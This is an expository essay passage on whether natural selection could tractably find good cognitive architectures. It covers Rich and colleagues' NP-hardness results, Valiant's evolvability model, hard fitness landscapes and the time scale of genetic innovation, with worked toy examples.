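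### Leaving the hard part to evolution

The three theories all respond to the computational difficulty of classical rationality. On the classical account, a person deciding what to do considers every available action and every situation they might be in. They then pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This problem is NP-hard, so brains presumably do something else.

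According to the adaptive toolbox theory, associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, people use quick rules that ignore most of the available information, such as expecting the more famous tennis player to win. Massive modularity is the view that the mind consists entirely of specialized modules, such as one for detecting cheats, that each use only a little information. Resource rationality keeps the idea of optimization but defines the best decision as the one that best balances results against the effort of thinking.

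Any of these would make thinking fast if people had the right rules or modules for their surroundings. In all three theories, evolution supplied them. Resource rationality clearly needs this, because finding the best balance between results and effort is itself an optimization problem. Gigerenzer and others object that each added constraint makes that problem harder. People could use a quick rule to choose among their quick rules, but that rule would also have to be found. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, reply that people never have to solve the problem, because evolution has already found good mechanisms for most decisions. *The evolutionary foundations of resource-rational analysis* (2020), a commentary on their article, recommends relying on evolution even more, partly to overcome the theory's remaining challenges.

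Rich and colleagues object that this only moves the intractability from the brain to evolution. An organism with a good set of rules can decide quickly even if the rules took a long time to find.

### The Architecture Adaptation problem

To make the objection precise, Rich and colleagues define a problem called Architecture Adaptation. Each instance specifies:

- a set $S$ of situations that the organism may face and a set $A$ of actions it can take;
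- a perception function $p$, which turns each situation $s$ into a representation $p(s)$, written as a string of zeros and ones (two situations may look the same);
- a value function $m$, which scores what the organism does in a situation from 0 for the worst choice to 1 for the best;
- a class of permitted architectures, where an architecture $C$ consists of one or more rules that turn representations into actions, and has a cost;
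- a threshold $v_{\min}$, which must be above zero, and a cost limit $d_{\max}$.

The task is to find an architecture in the permitted class that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} m\big(C(p(s)),\, s\big) \ge v_{\min} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{cost}(C) \le d_{\max}.$$

The organism's actions must score at least $v_{\min}$ on average across all situations, and its architecture must not use too many resources. Each theory of the mind corresponds to a different class of architectures. Resource use varies only under resource rationality and is treated as zero under the other theories.

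| Theory | Permitted architectures | Finding a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive toolbox | one quick rule that uses only $k$ of the $n$ bits in a representation | NP-hard |
| Massive modularity | several rules, at most a third as many as there are situations, each using only $k$ bits | NP-hard |
| Resource rationality | one quick rule, with a limit on its cost | NP-hard |
| Classical rationality | one rule that always picks the action with the highest expected utility | tractable |

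The problem would be easy without these restrictions and with the situations listed one by one, because one could write down the best action for each representation. Rich and colleagues limit the number of modules to exclude such lookup tables. The hard part is finding a small set of rules that can replace a large table, much as the genome grows a brain from compact rules.

In one respect the problem is easier than the one evolution faced, because the solver is given a complete description of the environment, including the value of every action in every situation. Natural selection has no such description and depends on which organisms leave offspring.

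### An animal that can use two cues

Suppose an animal should flee from six dangers and otherwise graze. It is safe half the time, so $S$ contains the six dangers and six copies of the safe situation. There are four cues, but the animal's brain can use only two of them. Leopards, lions and fires have a smell. Birds give alarm calls when there is an eagle, a snake or a flood. The grass rustles around leopards, lions and snakes. Herds run from lions, fires and floods. No cue occurs when the animal is safe.

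For any pair of cues, the best rule is to flee if either is present. The animal keeps grazing when a danger produces neither cue, because it can't tell that danger from safety.

| Cues used | Dangers missed | Situations handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| smell and alarm calls | none | 12 of 12 |
| alarm calls and rustling | fire | 11 of 12 |
| alarm calls and running herds | leopard | 11 of 12 |
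| rustling and running herds | eagle | 11 of 12 |
| smell and rustling | eagle, flood | 10 of 12 |
| smell and running herds | eagle, snake | 10 of 12 |

If $v_{\min}$ is 1, only smell and alarm calls will do, and finding them takes at most six comparisons. With 60 dangers and 100 cues, of which the animal can use 20, there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ sets of cues. This is close to the number of individuals in our line of descent since the first neurons, generously estimated at $6 \times 10^{20}$. With 300 dangers and 500 cues, of which the animal can use 100, there are about $2 \times 10^{107}$ sets.

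A search through many possibilities can be easy if there is a shortcut. Rich and colleagues prove that no shortcut works in every case (assuming, as most theorists do, that NP-hard problems are intractable). Their proof is a reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, an NP-hard puzzle. Given $3q$ objects and a list of triples of them, the task is to choose $q$ triples that include every object exactly once. Any such puzzle can be rewritten as the animal's problem, with dangers as the objects and cues as the triples. Two cues can cover all six dangers only if no danger produces both. A fast method for choosing cues in every possible environment would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

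### Variations that don't make the problem easier

Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2017) proved in *Demons of Ecological Rationality* that finding a good toolbox is NP-hard, using a puzzle about networks. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) then tried several changes that might make the problem tractable, in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*. Here a toolbox is a set of short checklists. Each checklist goes through a few cues in order and takes the action attached to the first cue present, and another checklist selects which one to use. A toolbox's score is the share of situations in which it chooses a satisfactory action.

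They count 56,109,040 possible toolboxes for an environment with five yes-or-no features and ten actions, and $2.9 \times 10^{198}$ for one with 100 features. (The series probably contains an error, because it jumps to $4.3 \times 10^{45}$ at ten features, when the growth up to five suggests about $10^{13}$.)

Rich and colleagues show that finding a good toolbox stays hard even when one is guaranteed to exist, so the difficulty isn't confined to environments that have none. Suppose a fast method always found a good toolbox when there was one. That method could also solve any SAT problem, and SAT is NP-hard. One would translate the problem's wiring diagram into an environment, run the method and check the result. A toolbox that worked would translate back into a setting that solves the SAT problem, and if the method produced nothing that worked, no such setting would exist. So knowing that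 a suitable mind exists, as we do, doesn't by itself make one easy to find.

Gradual change doesn't help either, even if environments became more complex slowly and each generation inherited a toolbox that nearly worked. Rich and colleagues consider a toolbox that already suits its environment, and then change a single feature, situation or action. If a fast method could always make the necessary adjustment, one could build up any environment piece by piece, adjusting the toolbox after each addition. This would produce a good toolbox for the finished environment in a polynomial number of steps. Finding such a toolbox has already been shown to be hard, so adjusting one must be hard too.

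The reason is that a small change in the environment can require a large change in the toolbox. Before eagles arrive, an animal that uses rustling and running herds as cues handles every situation correctly. After they arrive, the only perfect pair is smell and alarm calls, so the animal has to replace both cues. In this example selection could replace them one at a time, because alarm calls and rustling do no worse than the original pair. In a larger environment, every intermediate step might be worse, and a population that only kept improvements would get stuck. But the proof shows only that some sequences of small changes include a hard step, not how often natural sequences do.

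The results also hold for any fixed threshold above zero, however low, but this is a weaker claim than it sounds. If we add 108 situations in which the animal dies whatever it does, the best pair of cues handles 12 situations out of 120, and no other pair handles more than 11. A 10 per cent threshold is then exactly as demanding as perfection was before. If there were only ten actions and every situation had at least one satisfactory action, the animal could meet a 10 per cent threshold simply by repeating whichever action was satisfactory most often. So the environments that make low thresholds hard must have either many actions or many situations in which nothing works. Situations that kill every competitor equally do not affect which one leaves more offspring, so we learn little from low thresholds about how demanding natural selection is.

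### Why the classical maximizer is easy to evolve

Classical rationality gives the opposite result, because a single short program works in every environment. The program lists the available actions and the situations the organism might be in, calculates the expected utility of each action and picks the action with the highest. Evolution only has to supply this program, whose length doesn't grow with the complexity of the environment. Rich and colleagues conclude that adapting this architecture is tractable, even though using it is intractable. They also conclude that adaptation is intractable for several architectures that are tractable to use.

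This doesn't help explain human brains, because the program would take far too long to run. If an organism is uncertain about 100 independent yes-or-no facts, there are $2^{100}$ situations it might be in. A brain that checked $10^{15}$ of them a second would need 40 million years to make one decision. The program also needs information about how good each action would be in each situation. A program of fixed length can't contain that information for every environment, so the organism would have to get it from somewhere else.

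Rich and colleagues argue that rivals to the classical account have no advantage over it as long as nobody has explained how the rival architectures evolved. They don't claim that the classical account is right. Their argument seems fair, but their theorems cover particular classes of architecture, and other fast architectures may be easier to find.

### Do the theorems apply to natural selection?

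Rich and colleagues argue that the limits on computer algorithms also apply to evolution, even though it involves chance and has no goal. Evolution is a randomized process of mutation, reproduction and selection, and a computer could simulate such a process by tossing coins. If evolution reliably found good architectures with polynomially many organisms and generations, and a computer could quickly work out which organisms survived, the simulation would be a fast randomized algorithm for an NP-hard problem. They rule this out by assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast deterministic algorithm (P ≠ NP) and that coin tosses never make an intractable problem tractable (P = BPP). Theorists widely accept both assumptions, which together imply the assumption behind the Ingenia theorem.

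In *On the Futility of Blind Search*, Culberson also argues that these conjectures matter for evolutionary algorithms. He compares them with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method outperforms any other when averaged over all possible problems. He thinks the complexity conjectures put much tighter limits on what an evolutionary algorithm can achieve. But he questions whether natural evolution has much to do with optimization.

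Another objection is that evolution didn't have to be reliable. Most lineages never developed anything like a human brain, and many died out. But if one lineage in $n^2$ succeeds, where $n$ is the size of the problem, then $10n^2$ lineages, which is still polynomial in $n$, will almost certainly produce a success. Allowing for failed lineages therefore doesn't affect tractability unless successes are much rarer than that.

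Rich and colleagues reject extremely rare success as an explanation. They argue that if a coin lands tails 100 times in a row, we should ask whether it is fair before we attribute the result to luck. They add that one lucky success would not be enough, because the environment keeps changing and the toolbox has to change with it. This is a reasonable standard for an explanation, but their coin example leaves out the number of trials. The chance of 100 tails in a row is about one in $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. If each of the $6 \times 10^{31}$ animals that have lived since the first neurons had tossed 100 coins, about 47 of them would have got all tails, though with 200 coins each, almost certainly none would have.

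NP-hardness doesn't account for the number of available trials either. To show why exponential algorithms are hopeless, Rich and colleagues use a problem of size 60. They put $2^{60}$ at about $10^{20}$ steps, which would take about the lifetime of the universe at 1,000 steps a second. The correct figure is about $10^{18}$ steps, or 37 million years, which is still far too long for a person making a decision. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* accordingly dismisses any account of human thought that would need more particles than the universe contains and millions of years to finish. But evolution had millions of years, and $10^{18}$ trials are a tiny fraction of the number of animals that have lived.

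Evolution could therefore search many more possibilities than a single brain can. A brain that performs $10^{15}$ operations in a one-second decision could search about 50 bits exhaustively, compared with about 106 for all animals since the first neurons. Once evolution has found a good rule, every descendant can also inherit it without repeating the search. But moving the search to evolution adds at most 56 bits. If only individuals in our own line of descent count, the limit falls to about 69 bits, a gain of 19. When each additional bit doubles the number of operations needed, this would help only if the problem was already small.

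Organisms also choose and alter their environments, whereas the situations in Architecture Adaptation are fixed. An animal that can't detect eagles might stay under trees, where there are none. If avoiding situations had no drawbacks, the problem would be trivial, since the animal could stay in a single situation it handled well. Real animals have to find food and mates, so they can't avoid every difficulty, and evolution also has to produce good habitat choices.

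The perception function is fixed too. Rich and colleagues say that letting perception evolve too couldn't make the problem easier. This is true if each instance specifies which perception functions are possible, because some instances will then allow only one. But if perception could evolve freely, an animal might acquire a sense organ that signaled only "danger" or "safe", and one cue would be enough.

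The most serious objection is that the proofs concern the worst case, while evolution dealt with particular environments on Earth. Guerzhoy makes a similar objection to the Ingenia theorem. Rich and colleagues accept that the intractability may come from combinations of conditions that never occur in nature. They reply that supporters of the toolbox theory should then say which combinations they exclude, and prove that the problem is tractable without them. That is a good reply to theorists who claim that their account of the mind is tractable, but it does not show that Earth's environments were hard cases for evolution. Those environments may be as untypical as natural proteins, which, according to *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, bear almost no resemblance to the cases that make folding NP-hard.

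### A friendly world

Rich and colleagues treat evolution's success as something to explain, not as proof that their theorems are irrelevant. Anyone who uses existing minds as evidence that a mind is easy to find should treat it the same way. If the theorems describe the kind of problem evolution faced, evolution must have succeeded because of something about the cases that actually arose, or by luck.

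Rich and colleagues offer only a speculative answer. They doubt that evolution made all of cognition tractable by design, because that would leave too much work to evolution. They find it more plausible that evolution did part of the work by producing minds that can flexibly configure their own strategies for choosing actions. On its own, this would move the difficulty again, from evolution to learning. Their toolbox results apply to any process of adaptation, including learning, individual development and cultural change, and combining these processes does not remove the limit.

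Rich and colleagues therefore suggest that the world must somehow be "friendly", perhaps to both cognition and evolution, tending to present tasks that minds can solve. In the animal's case, a friendly world might be one where most dangers produce several cues, so that many pairs would work, or where each useful cue improves survival whatever the other cue is. Selection could then find a good pair without trying many combinations. This matches the favourable-landscape reading of evolution's success. It doesn't rely on billions of years or vast numbers of organisms, and they never appeal to either.

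Experience with evolutionary algorithms gives the suggestion some support. According to *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?*, these programs generally produce satisfactory results only after much adjustment, and only on problems with suitable properties. Natural selection had no programmer to adjust it, so on this evidence it would have depended even more on the properties of the problem. But Rich and colleagues acknowledge that calling the world friendly is "still not an explanation". Someone would have to specify which features of the world make the search easier and prove that they are enough to make it tractable.

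## Which targets can selection reach in a feasible number of generations?

A full account of what makes evolution's search easy must separate the behaviours selection can find from those it can't. In *Evolvability*, Leslie Valiant (2009) treats natural selection as a restricted form of learning and asks which behaviours a population can acquire with polynomially many organisms and generations, without relying on unlikely events.

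### Valiant's definition

An organism in Valiant's model faces situations described by $n$ conditions, $x_1$ to $x_n$. Each is $+1$ or $-1$, depending, for example, on whether a cell contains a certain protein. Every situation $x$ has a best response $f(x)$, also $+1$ or $-1$, such as whether to make one more protein. Valiant calls $f$ the ideal function. The organism's genes give it some rule $r$, and its performance is

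$$\text{Perf}_f(r, D) = \sum_x f(x)\, r(x)\, D(x),$$

where $D(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs. A rule that is always right scores 1, one that is always wrong scores $-1$, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

Each generation then goes as follows:

1. The current rule produces a set of mutants, whose number is at most polynomial in $n$.
2. Each mutant meets a polynomial number of random situations, and its score is its average performance in them.
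3. A mutant is beneficial if it scores better than the current rule by at least a small tolerance $t$, and neutral if the difference is smaller than that.
4. A beneficial mutant replaces the current rule if there is one. Otherwise a neutral one does, or the rule stays as it is.

A class of ideal functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any function in the class from any starting rule. Getting close means reaching a performance above $1 - \epsilon$, with probability above $1 - \epsilon$, in a number of generations polynomial in $n$ and $1/\epsilon$. Valiant requires success from any starting rule because the environment may change, and evolution then has to continue from the rule it has already reached.

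Selection in this model depends only on total scores. If two mutants each make ten mistakes, it makes no difference which situations they got wrong. Valiant justifies this on the grounds that the relationship between genes and behaviour is complicated and cannot guide mutation.

### A rule that selection can find

Suppose that a cell should make a protein only when proteins 1 and 4 are both present, and that all combinations of proteins are equally common. The cell starts by making the protein all the time. Mutations can add a requirement, remove one, or swap one for another. Selection could then take this route:

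| The cell makes the protein when | Situations handled wrongly | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| always | 3 in 4 | −0.5 |
| 2 is present | 1 in 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 are present | 1 in 4 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 4 are present | 1 in 8 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 4 are present | none | 1 |

The first mutation adds an irrelevant requirement but still helps, because the cell stops making the protein in many situations where it shouldn't. After later mutations add the right requirements, dropping protein 2 becomes an improvement.

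Rules that require certain conditions to be present, and never require one to be absent, are called monotone conjunctions. Valiant proves that they are evolvable when all situations are equally common. His method needs about $n^2$ mutants per generation and on the order of $n \log(n/\epsilon)$ generations.

Whether evolution could afford this is less clear. The proof uses on the order of $(n/\epsilon)^6$ experiences to test each mutant, because some improvements are very small. With 100 conditions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that comes to roughly

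$$10^{18} \times 10^4 \times 700 = 7 \times 10^{24}$$

experiences in all, ignoring constant factors. With 1,000 conditions it comes to about $10^{34}$, which is more than the $6 \times 10^{31}$ animals that have lived since the first neurons. These figures are enough to guarantee success, and evolution may need far fewer. An animal also has many experiences in its life. But Valiant hopes to leave "little doubt" that evolvable mechanisms can arise in realistic populations and periods, and a polynomial bound doesn't guarantee that.

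The performance measure also gives little weight to rare situations. If a rule has ten requirements, a cell that never responds is right in 1,023 of 1,024 situations and scores 0.998. That is good enough for most choices of $\epsilon$, although failing to respond in the one remaining situation may kill the cell. Counting dangerous situations as more frequent could correct for this, but the proof for monotone conjunctions would no longer apply directly, because it assumes all situations are equally common.

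### Why parity gives no signal

A parity function depends on whether an odd number of certain conditions hold. Suppose an animal receives three signals, A, B and C, and should respond when exactly one of A and C is on, regardless of B. The table compares this target with two wrong rules, one that uses A and B and one that uses all three signals.

| Signals on | Target (A, C) | Rule using A, B | Rule using A, B, C |
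|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | no |
| C | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| B, C | yes | yes | no |
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| A, C | no | yes | no |
| A, B | yes | no | no |
| A, B, C | no | no | yes |

Each wrong rule agrees with the target in four of the eight situations, so each has a performance of 0, even the last one, which contains both of the right signals. Two different parity rules disagree whenever an odd number of the signals that only one of them uses are on, and this happens in exactly half of all situations. With $n$ signals there are $2^n$ parity rules, and all but one of them perform no better than guessing.

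Rules of other kinds don't help much either. If all situations are equally common, the squares of any rule's performances on all $2^n$ parity targets add up to 1, so a rule can reach a performance of 0.001 or more on at most a million targets. With 100 signals there are about $10^{30}$ targets, so selection would need to test about $10^{24}$ rules to include at least one that performs this well on each target. Adding 20 more signals would multiply this number by about a million.

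Valiant concludes that parity functions are not evolvable, whatever the genes are like and however mutation works. He derives this from a theorem by Michael Kearns about learning from statistics. Unlike the theorems on Architecture Adaptation, the result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproven conjecture. Valiant answers the objection that parity seems biologically unnatural by saying that his theory predicts this, since organisms can't have evolved to rely on such functions.

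### Which other functions are evolvable?

In 2008, Vitaly Feldman showed that a class is evolvable exactly when it can be learned efficiently from correlational statistical queries. In such a query, the learner proposes a rule and receives an estimate of how well the rule correlates with the target, without seeing individual examples. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states each direction of this equivalence as a theorem.

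This makes it much easier to prove that a class is evolvable, because one can design a learning method without inventing mutations. But the resulting mutations may look nothing like those in real organisms. Valiant's definition allows any mutation process that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, including ones that keep a record of earlier rules in the genome. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) remarks that the model doesn't use language or metaphors familiar to biologists.

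Whether selection can reach a target efficiently depends heavily on how often each situation occurs. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (Feldman, 2011) shows that no evolutionary process in Valiant's original model can find conjunctions efficiently under every distribution of situations. Conjunctions are evolvable under all distributions if organisms can respond by degrees and the penalty is the square of the error, because graded responses give selection more information. *On the Evolvability of Monotone Conjunctions with an Evolutionary Mutation Mechanism* (Diochnos, 2021) shows that when each condition holds independently with the same probability $p$, monotone conjunctions are evolvable by the mutation mechanism it studies if $p$ is at most a third or exactly a half.

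Recombination can reduce the number of generations needed. In 2011, Varun Kanade extended Valiant's model to sexual reproduction. He showed that some functions, including conjunctions under restricted distributions, can evolve in exponentially fewer generations than earlier methods needed, although the population has to be larger. This trade-off would suit animals, which have had vast populations but only hundreds of millions of generations. Recombination doesn't make parity evolvable, because selection still depends only on performance and all the wrong parity rules score 0.

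Fidalgo and Ye (2025) describe the framework as largely untested. They simulate it with a genetic algorithm on six classes of function, including parity and monotone conjunctions. Such a simulation can show how fast the process runs in practice, but not whether organisms face problems of these kinds.

### Building in stages

Conjunctions are very simple compared with anything a brain does. Valiant explains complex organisms through what he calls "evolvable target pursuit", in which evolution reaches a series of targets that are each evolvable on their own. Once a cell can detect that proteins 1 and 4 are present, later rules can use that detector's output as a new condition. Circuits of any complexity can arise this way as long as each layer is beneficial by itself.

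Under these conditions, even a target as hard as parity becomes easy to reach. Suppose the environment first rewards an animal for telling whether exactly one of two signals is on, then for combining that result with a third signal, and so on up to 100 signals. Each of the 99 stages requires choosing two inputs and one of the 16 possible rules for combining them. With 100 available inputs there are 4,950 pairs, which gives about 79,000 candidates at each stage and fewer than eight million in total. A search for the whole parity rule at once would have to cover about $10^{30}$ candidates.

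Valiant thinks this may explain why organisms are modular. If selection can only find functions of limited complexity in one stage, complex systems have to consist of many small parts. However, he attributes the sequence of targets to a "serendipitous" combination of the environment and earlier evolution. The theory therefore doesn't explain why there were suitable intermediate targets on the way to the human brain, or how long each took to appear.

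### Can a population even reach a peak?

Biologists more often describe evolution as climbing a fitness landscape than as pursuing a target. They have usually assumed that a population soon reaches a local peak, where no single mutation would increase fitness. Artem Kaznatcheev disputed this in *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019). The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* summarizes his claim as turning the mountain into a maze.

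Kaznatcheev distinguishes three kinds of landscape. In a smooth landscape, whether a mutation helps or harms never depends on the other genes. If there are $n$ genes with two versions each, any uphill walk reaches the single peak in at most $n$ steps, because each step permanently corrects one gene. In a semismooth landscape, whether a mutation helps or harms can depend on other genes, but two mutations that are each harmful alone are never beneficial together, and there is still only one peak. In a rugged landscape, two mutations can each be harmful alone but beneficial together, and there may be many peaks.

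A semismooth landscape can contain very long uphill walks. Mathematicians know a standard example as the Klee–Minty cube, which with three genes looks like this:

| Genotype | Fitness | Fitter neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 001, 010, 100 |
| 001 | 1 | 011, 101 |
| 011 | 2 | 010, 111 |
| 010 | 3 | 110 |
| 110 | 4 | 111, 100 |
| 111 | 5 | 101 |
| 101 | 6 | 100 |
| 100 | 7 | none |

The peak is one mutation away from 000, but a population that always takes the smallest available improvement goes through all eight genotypes to reach it, in seven steps. With $n$ genes, the same pattern takes $2^n - 1$ steps. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so the number of generations limits the walk, not the number of organisms. With 27 genes, the walk takes 134 million steps, more than the $10^8$ generations that Worden allows for animals with brains.

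There is no reason to expect populations to favour small improvements, and one that took improvements at random would climb this particular landscape quickly. Kaznatcheev shows the stronger result that on some semismooth landscapes, populations can take exponentially many steps to reach the only peak even if they move to a random fitter neighbour, and on others even if they always move to the fittest one. He calls a family of landscapes hard if it contains cases where reaching a local peak takes more than polynomial time, and easy otherwise.

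On a hard fitness landscape, populations keep improving but don't reach a local peak in a feasible number of generations. A rugged landscape, which has many local peaks, isn't necessarily hard. If there are 1,000 genes with two variants each, and every genotype has a random fitness, about one genotype in 1,001 is a local peak. Populations then get stuck at mediocre peaks after a few uphill steps.

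### Hardness for every evolutionary process

The results so far concern populations that move uphill one mutation at a time. Real populations can also cross fitness valleys by chance, recombine genes or spread out over many genotypes. To cover these possibilities, Kaznatcheev uses the NK model, in which each of $N$ genes makes a contribution to fitness that depends on its own version and those of $K$ other genes.

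Finding a local peak in this model belongs to a class of problems called PLS, for "polynomial local search". A computer can quickly check whether a genotype is a peak by comparing it with its $N$ neighbours. A peak always exists, because an uphill walk through finitely many genotypes must end, so the only difficulty is reaching one. A SAT problem, by contrast, may have no solution.

A problem is PLS-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in PLS. Finding a local peak in the NK model is PLS-complete even when $K = 2$. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* explains that, as a result, no evolutionary dynamics can efficiently reach a local peak on all such landscapes if some problems in PLS have no polynomial-time solution. Most theorists believe that such problems exist, but nobody has proved it. The argument covers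 any process that a computer can simulate in polynomial time, including sex, valley crossing and structured populations.

Surprisingly few interactions are enough, but this is again a worst-case result. The proof shows that one can arrange genes with two dependencies each so that climbing the landscape amounts to solving a hard problem. It doesn't show that natural genomes contain such arrangements, and Kaznatcheev leaves how often hard landscapes occur in nature as an open empirical question.

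Later work narrows down which patterns of gene interaction allow exponentially long uphill walks. One can draw a landscape as a graph with a point for each gene and a line between any two genes that interact. Kaznatcheev, David Cohen and Peter Jeavons proved that if each gene has two versions and the graph is a tree, meaning it has no loops, then every uphill walk takes a number of steps at most quadratic in the number of genes. If genes can have three versions instead, some uphill walks are exponentially long even when the genes form a single chain and interact only with their neighbours. Even with only two versions, landscapes whose graphs are slightly more tangled than trees can have exponentially long walks.

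Those walks don't always go to the fittest neighbour. For populations that do, Cohen, Kaznatcheev and two colleagues built landscapes in 2020 that take exponentially many steps to climb, using graphs of treewidth seven (a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree). In 2024 Kaznatcheev and Melle van Marle did the same with graphs of pathwidth four (a measure of how far a graph is from being a chain). So a sparse and orderly network of interactions doesn't guarantee an easy landscape. Even an easy landscape may take too long to climb. If the number of steps grows as the square of the number of genes, 20,000 genes require on the order of 400 million steps.

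*Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a simulator for testing these ideas on easy and hard examples. It cites Richard Lenski's long-running *E. coli* experiment in connection with open-ended evolution, the possibility that populations can improve indefinitely. Lenski's bacteria have kept gaining fitness for tens of thousands of generations in a constant environment. We would expect this on a hard landscape, but it might also happen on a smooth one, because a genome of several million letters could have thousands of small, independent improvements still to make.

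### How long does it take to find a new gene?

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) study how the time a population takes to find a DNA sequence with a new function grows with the sequence's length $L$. They find that on many landscapes it grows exponentially, even if selection favours sequences closer to the target across a broad region around it. Wilf and Ewens, by contrast, found that a search takes very few rounds, but they assumed that selection rewards every correct letter from the beginning.

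A population first has to reach the region where selection helps, and random mutation tends to move it away. Each position has four possible letters, so a random sequence matches the target at about a quarter of its positions. Once half the letters are right, a random mutation spoils a correct letter half the time but corrects a wrong one only a sixth of the time, because two of the three possible changes to a wrong letter produce another wrong one. Without selection, the sequence drifts back towards matching the target at only a quarter of its positions.

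The table shows how much the width of the region matters for a target of 1,000 letters. It gives the average number of random sequences one would have to try to find one where selection starts to help.

| Correct letters needed before selection helps | Random sequences needed |
|---|---|
| 250 | about 2 |
| 300 | several thousand |
| 400 | about $6 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 500 | about $10^{64}$ |

If selection starts at 500 correct letters, it would guide the population through the second half of the problem. The region where selection works, which contains every sequence with at least 500 correct letters, is enormous, but blind search would still almost certainly fail to find it. If each of the $10^{40}$ cells that have ever lived had tried a different random sequence, the chance that any of them would have found this region is about one in $10^{24}$.

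For the same reason, many populations searching in parallel do not solve the problem. A million populations can shorten the expected time by at most a factor of a million, but if selection starts when half the letters are right, a target only 100 letters longer takes nearly two million times as long to find. Parallel search does help when the sequence is short. A target of 100 letters takes only about 15 million random sequences, which a bacterial population could test easily. A target of 500 letters takes about $3 \times 10^{32}$, slightly more than the number of animals that have lived.

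### Starting again from nearby

Chatterjee and colleagues then propose a regeneration process that would make the time polynomial. In this process, organisms keep producing new copies of a starting sequence that is only $k$ letters away from the target. Gene duplication could do this, because the organism keeps the original gene while the spare copy is free to change. Most copies drift away from the target and become useless, but the search can always start again from new ones.

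The chance that the first $k$ mutations in a copy are exactly the right ones is $k!/(3L)^k$, so the expected number of attempts is about

$$\frac{(3L)^k}{k!}.$$

For a fixed distance $k$, the number of attempts is a polynomial in the number of letters, $L$. With 1,000 letters, covering a distance of two letters takes 4.5 million attempts, three takes 4.5 billion, and ten takes about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$. The process therefore makes the search tractable in the technical sense, but feasible only over very short distances.

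The distance would be even shorter in our line of descent. At a human mutation rate of about $10^{-8}$ per letter, a gene of 1,000 letters changes about once in 100,000 generations. The $6 \times 10^{20}$ individuals that our lineage may have had since the first neurons would have produced about $6 \times 10^{15}$ mutations in one such gene. This is enough to expect success at four letters, but not quite at five, even if every individual had carried a spare copy.

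The result depends on having a starting sequence close to the target, so we still have to explain where that sequence came from. This is easier to explain because existing genes are not random sequences. If working proteins form a connected network, as Maynard Smith argued, a copy of one useful gene may well be a few letters away from another useful gene. Evolution could then reach distant sequences through many short searches, provided each one ends in something useful enough to keep.

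### Do brains have to be peaks?

None of these results settles whether evolution's search for brains was tractable, because nobody has the information needed to apply them to anything as complex as a brain. Applying Valiant's theory requires knowing which functions the circuits of a developing brain compute, and whether evolution acquired them in one stage or many. Applying Kaznatcheev's requires a map of how the genes involved interact, and applying Chatterjee's requires knowing how far each new gene was from an existing one.

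Kaznatcheev's results also have limited bearing on the existence of brains. They concern how long a population takes to reach a local fitness peak, and the human brain need not be at one. On a hard landscape, a population can keep gaining fitness for as long as it lasts, because beneficial mutations never run out. If a human-like mind lies partway up such a landscape, evolution could have produced it without getting near a peak. So our existence doesn't show that our ancestors' landscape was easy, and it wouldn't be puzzling if that landscape were proved hard.

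The size of the gains still matters. If fitness doubles over an uphill walk of $2^{60}$ steps, the average step improves it by less than one part in $10^{18}$. Chance has more influence than selection on mutations whose advantage is much smaller than one divided by the population size, so no animal population could follow such a path. An exponentially long walk can produce a brain only if most of the improvement comes early, in steps large enough for selection to act on.

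Valiant's and Chatterjee's results concern reaching particular targets, whereas many different designs might have made a useful brain. But Chatterjee and colleagues show that the search can still take exponential time with many targets, if they are scattered evenly through the space. The number of targets matters less than whether some of them are close to what organisms already have.

### Evolving a learner instead of a behaviour

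Evolution can also produce an animal that learns a behaviour that selection can't reach directly. Parity, for example, is not evolvable, but an individual can learn it in polynomial time from noise-free examples.

Take the animal with three signals again. It doesn't know which of them count, so let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each be 1 if the corresponding signal counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each experience gives one equation, in which only the sum's being odd or even matters:

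- A alone is on, and responding is right, so $a$ is odd and must be 1.
- A and B are on, and responding is right, so $a + b$ is odd and $b$ must be 0.
- All three are on, and responding is wrong, so $a + b + c$ is even and $c$ must be 1.

Three experiences are enough to identify A and C. With 100 signals, a little over 100 random experiences are usually enough, and solving the equations takes about a million simple operations. By Cotra's estimate, a nematode's nervous system performs that many in less than two minutes. Selection would need about $10^{24}$ tests to get even a faint signal.

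The learner succeeds where selection fails because it can combine information about what happened in each situation. Selection depends only on how well each animal did overall, and an animal with any wrong parity rule does no better than one that guesses. A learner that used only its average success over many experiences would fail for the same reason.

A population of such learners could also learn any parity rule its environment imposed, and a different one the next year. The genes only have to supply the method for solving the equations, which is the same for all $2^{100}$ rules, just as the classical maximizer's program is the same in every environment. Learning may also make evolution's search easier, as Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan suggested based on a 1987 simulation.

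Parity is in some respects a favorable example for learning. If even a small fixed fraction of the experiences are misleading, the equations contradict each other, and no one knows a polynomial-time method for recovering the rule. Animals also seldom find out what the right response would have been. And although a program that solves equations is easy to write, selection may not be able to find one. A half-finished equation solver may give no advantage, in which case the whole method would have to arise by chance.

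A general learning method is a single target. Whether evolution could find it in a feasible number of generations depends on how long the method is and on whether its parts were useful before the whole was complete. Simple forms of learning, at least, are useful on their own. An animal that stops reacting to a harmless touch saves energy, and one that avoids a food that made it ill may live longer. Selection could therefore have improved learning gradually, even where it could never have found the learned behaviour directly.

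## Were the fitness landscapes that led to brains easy to search?

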